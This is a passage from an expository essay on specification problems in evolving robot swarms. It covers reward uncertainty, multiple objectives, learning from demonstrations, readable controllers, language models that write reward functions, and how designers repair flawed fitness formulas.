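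Caution can also go wrong, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as a pot of gold that was absent in training. In one version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot tries to stay where it is when its estimates of the reward vary widely. A swarm that did this could become a motionless cluster, one of the degenerate solutions designers most want to prevent.

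Later work has developed the idea, though apparently nobody has tested it on an evolved swarm. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) accepts that the written reward is imperfect, but instead of trying to recover the true one, it gives less weight to rewards where both the learned models and people are uncertain. This would not have helped with the split flocks if everyone had been confident in the local formula.

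### Separate objectives

Kuckling's review *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (2023) calls the choice of an objective function a major issue in evolving swarms. One alternative it covers is keeping several objectives separate, so designers don't have to choose weights in advance.

Trianni and López-Ibáñez show how a second objective can help without replacing the first. They simulated six robots in a round arena with 18 lit beacons. A beacon switched off when enough robots were within 25 centimetres of it at once, and the score was the share of beacons switched off. When it took three robots to switch off a beacon, most of the 20 runs scored at or near zero for many generations, because random controllers never cooperated.

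The experimenters then added an objective for the number of beacons each robot visited and kept it separate from the original score. Every run now produced suitable controllers. If visits had been the only score, robots could have done well by driving from beacon to beacon without waiting for help. With separate scores, selection could favor visits as an intermediate step, while the experimenters still judged the controllers by the beacons the robots switched off.

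This remedy depends on the designer naming the right objectives. Trianni and López-Ibáñez had to realise that robots that stay at the first beacon they find will usually end up at different ones. Keeping objectives separate cannot reveal a missing one. A split flock and a single flock can score equally on both local cohesion and local alignment, so they would still tie if these were separate objectives.

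### Demonstrations

A person can demonstrate the desired behaviour instead of describing it in a formula. Kraus and Kuckling (2026) built a tool that lets a person direct a swarm by giving robots commands such as "stop" or "come". In their method, a neural network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the robots' own attempts, and the robots' controller receives a reward whenever the network mistakes an attempt for a demonstration.

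The experiments used three robots on six missions, with five runs per mission. Each run used a 51-second human demonstration, from which five recordings were generated.

| Mission | What the robots learned from the human demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Stand still | Matched the demonstrations |
| Move at full speed | Scored higher than the demonstrations |
| Move at 0.1 metres a second | Stopped and started at random, and did worse than before training |
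| Gather | Improved, but mostly stood still or approached each other slowly |
| Spread out | Did slightly better than before training |
| Forage | Wandered at random, but faster than before |

In the full-speed mission, the human demonstrations conveyed more than the speed formula did. The robots that copied the demonstrations turned less than those trained on the formula, and they covered the whole arena as the demonstrated robots had, without anyone having to specify that they should.

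The gathering mission had the opposite result. In the demonstrations, the robots gathered quickly and then stayed put, so most of each recording showed them standing still. The learners seem to have copied mainly that part. An accurate demonstration can therefore produce a motionless group, as badly balanced fitness functions are known to do.

Learning from demonstrations also depends on which features the system compares. Choosing these features, like choosing the terms of a fitness function, requires a judgement about what matters. Kraus and Kuckling described the swarm by five features, including average speed and distance from the centre, which came to 23 numbers at every time step. The network that evaluated the robots received only these numbers and the robots' actions, so it could not detect other differences. Kraus and Kuckling suspect that their choice of features caused some of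 the failures.

The method also assumes that somebody can produce the behaviour and that the robots can copy it. Kraus and Kuckling point out a paradox in earlier work, where the demonstrations usually came from a controller that could already do the task. Using a human operator avoids the paradox, but the operator sees more than the robots do. In the foraging mission, the operator usually scored more than 150 points by sending the robots back and forth between two areas. The robots could sense the colour of the floor only directly beneath them and never learned to navigate.

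When Kraus and Kuckling tested all the missions except foraging on real robots, nearly all the controllers produced recognisable versions of the demonstrated behaviour. One controller that should have spread the robots out gathered them instead. The missions were simple and used only three robots, so the results do not show whether a person could demonstrate a complex task to a large swarm.

### Controllers that people can read

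A person who can read a controller may notice a fault that isn't reflected in its fitness score. Jones evolved behaviour trees, which are branching structures of conditions and actions, because evolved controllers are often too hard to understand. Evolution tends to produce large trees, so Jones wrote tools that simplify them automatically. The simplified trees allowed him to explain the evolved controllers and improve them.

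Readability also has a drawback. Neupane and Goodrich first gave evolution 28 elementary behaviours from which to build trees, but useful combinations rarely appeared. They then joined some of them into larger units by hand, which reduced the total to 21. The evolved agents outperformed hand-written programs in foraging, in carrying objects together and in maintaining a nest. But the units contained some of the designers' ideas about how to do these tasks, even where the fitness function did not.

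Reading one controller is not enough to predict how a group will behave. The flocks split because of how the robots' actions combined. "Stay near your neighbours and face the same way" is a clear rule, and a reader could easily approve it without foreseeing that the swarm would divide. Neupane and Goodrich's agents each evolved their own tree, and their success depended on the differences between them, so a reader might have to consider up to 100 trees and how they interact.

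### Formulas written by language models

Language models can now write and revise reward functions. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) reviews several systems that do so. In one, Eureka, GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and a written description of the task. It wrote reward functions that matched or exceeded those of human experts, and revised them using the training results. Another, Text2Reward, achieved success rates above 94 per cent on new locomotion tasks.

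Language models may be especially useful for identifying requirements that people consider too obvious to state. Their training data probably includes many descriptions of flocks that travel and stay together, so a model could suggest fitness terms for both even if the designer mentioned neither. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the ability to write a formula is unlikely to be the main limit.

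The systems still need some way to tell whether a formula is good, and they obtain it from different places:

- *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward functions for robot navigation. People supply a description of the task, the measures of success, the constraints and a simple reward to start from. The language model proposes variants and revises them after seeing how the trained robots perform on those measures.
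- *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) applies the idea to cooperating agents. The system checks that each reward program is valid and selects among the programs by how well the trained agents achieve the task objective.
- *CRAFT* (2025) has a language model revise rewards for groups of robots. Its prompt contains a reward function that "was tried and failed", together with advice on how to improve it, so something else must first have recognised the failure.
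- CARD, another system in the review, has the language model itself judge whether the robots' behaviour matches what people intended.

If the system selects reward formulas by a fixed objective, any gap in that objective remains. If the objective were local cohesion and alignment, for example, a language model could write hundreds of reward formulas that make training faster, and the selected one might still produce flocks that split.

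Letting the model judge the behaviour is more promising, because it can take into account things that nobody measured. But it has to be given the right evidence, since a recording of one robot and its neighbours would look the same whether or not the rest of the swarm had left. If the same model also writes the reward, it may overlook the same requirement twice.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) examines a related choice for language models that write the agents' policies directly. It compares giving the model a single score with giving it several measures of how the group is doing, such as efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, and calls the design of this information "feedback engineering". With more measures, a model has a better chance of detecting a problem hidden by a high total, but somebody still has to choose the measures.

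Garzón Ramos and Hauert describe automatic methods as designing swarms for predefined task requirements. The remedies let people supply those requirements as demonstrations, judgements or descriptions in words instead of formulas. This can make it easier for people to state what they want, but each remedy still needs information from outside the search.

### Repairing the score as ordinary engineering

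Many engineers would say this is normal, because nobody expects the first version of a specification to be complete. Designers run the search, watch the result, correct the formula and run it again. A surprise in a simulator takes some computing time and harms nobody.

The record largely supports this view. Dorigo and colleagues stopped their s-bots from spinning by adding one term, and Ramos and colleagues reduced splitting by scoring the whole swarm. Such a repair can be quick. Reynolds imagined that a user found his birds' flight too smooth, and added a term that took up to 20 per cent off the score of flocks that flew too straight. The programming took about an hour, and he found good settings in a few two-hour runs on a laptop.

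Trying to anticipate everything could take more work than these repairs and give worse results. A designer who had ruled out every departure from the expected way of foraging would also have ruled out the droppers and collectors. Surprises can also help people discover what they want, because they can often recognise bad flocking more easily than they can define what good flocking is.

This reply works as long as somebody notices the failure before it does harm, and a high score can keep people from noticing. The best controller under local scoring earned 2.70 out of 3, and that number alone gave little reason to suspect that the swarm split in almost half its trials. Ramos and colleagues discovered the splitting by measuring something their formula left out.

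Watching the robots is not always enough either, because some failures are rare. If a swarm fails once in 1,000 trials, a designer who watches 20 trials has only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A swarm that then carries out 1,000 missions has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once. That risk may be acceptable for robots that gather in an arena, but not for drones flying over people.

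A surprise is also more serious if it first appears outside the simulator. Reynolds found the subflocks by trying his settings in simulated open space. Someone who had put the same settings straight into real aircraft would have discovered the subflocks only in flight. A fault in the simulator's physics can also stay hidden until real robots are used, however often the designer repeats the simulation.

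Designers have the least chance to correct mistakes in advance when robots evolve while they work. Under Bredeche and Montanier's algorithm, each robot replaces its controller at the end of every period, and no one inspects the new one first. A designer can still change the rules later, but by then the robots have already used the strategy that revealed the mistake.
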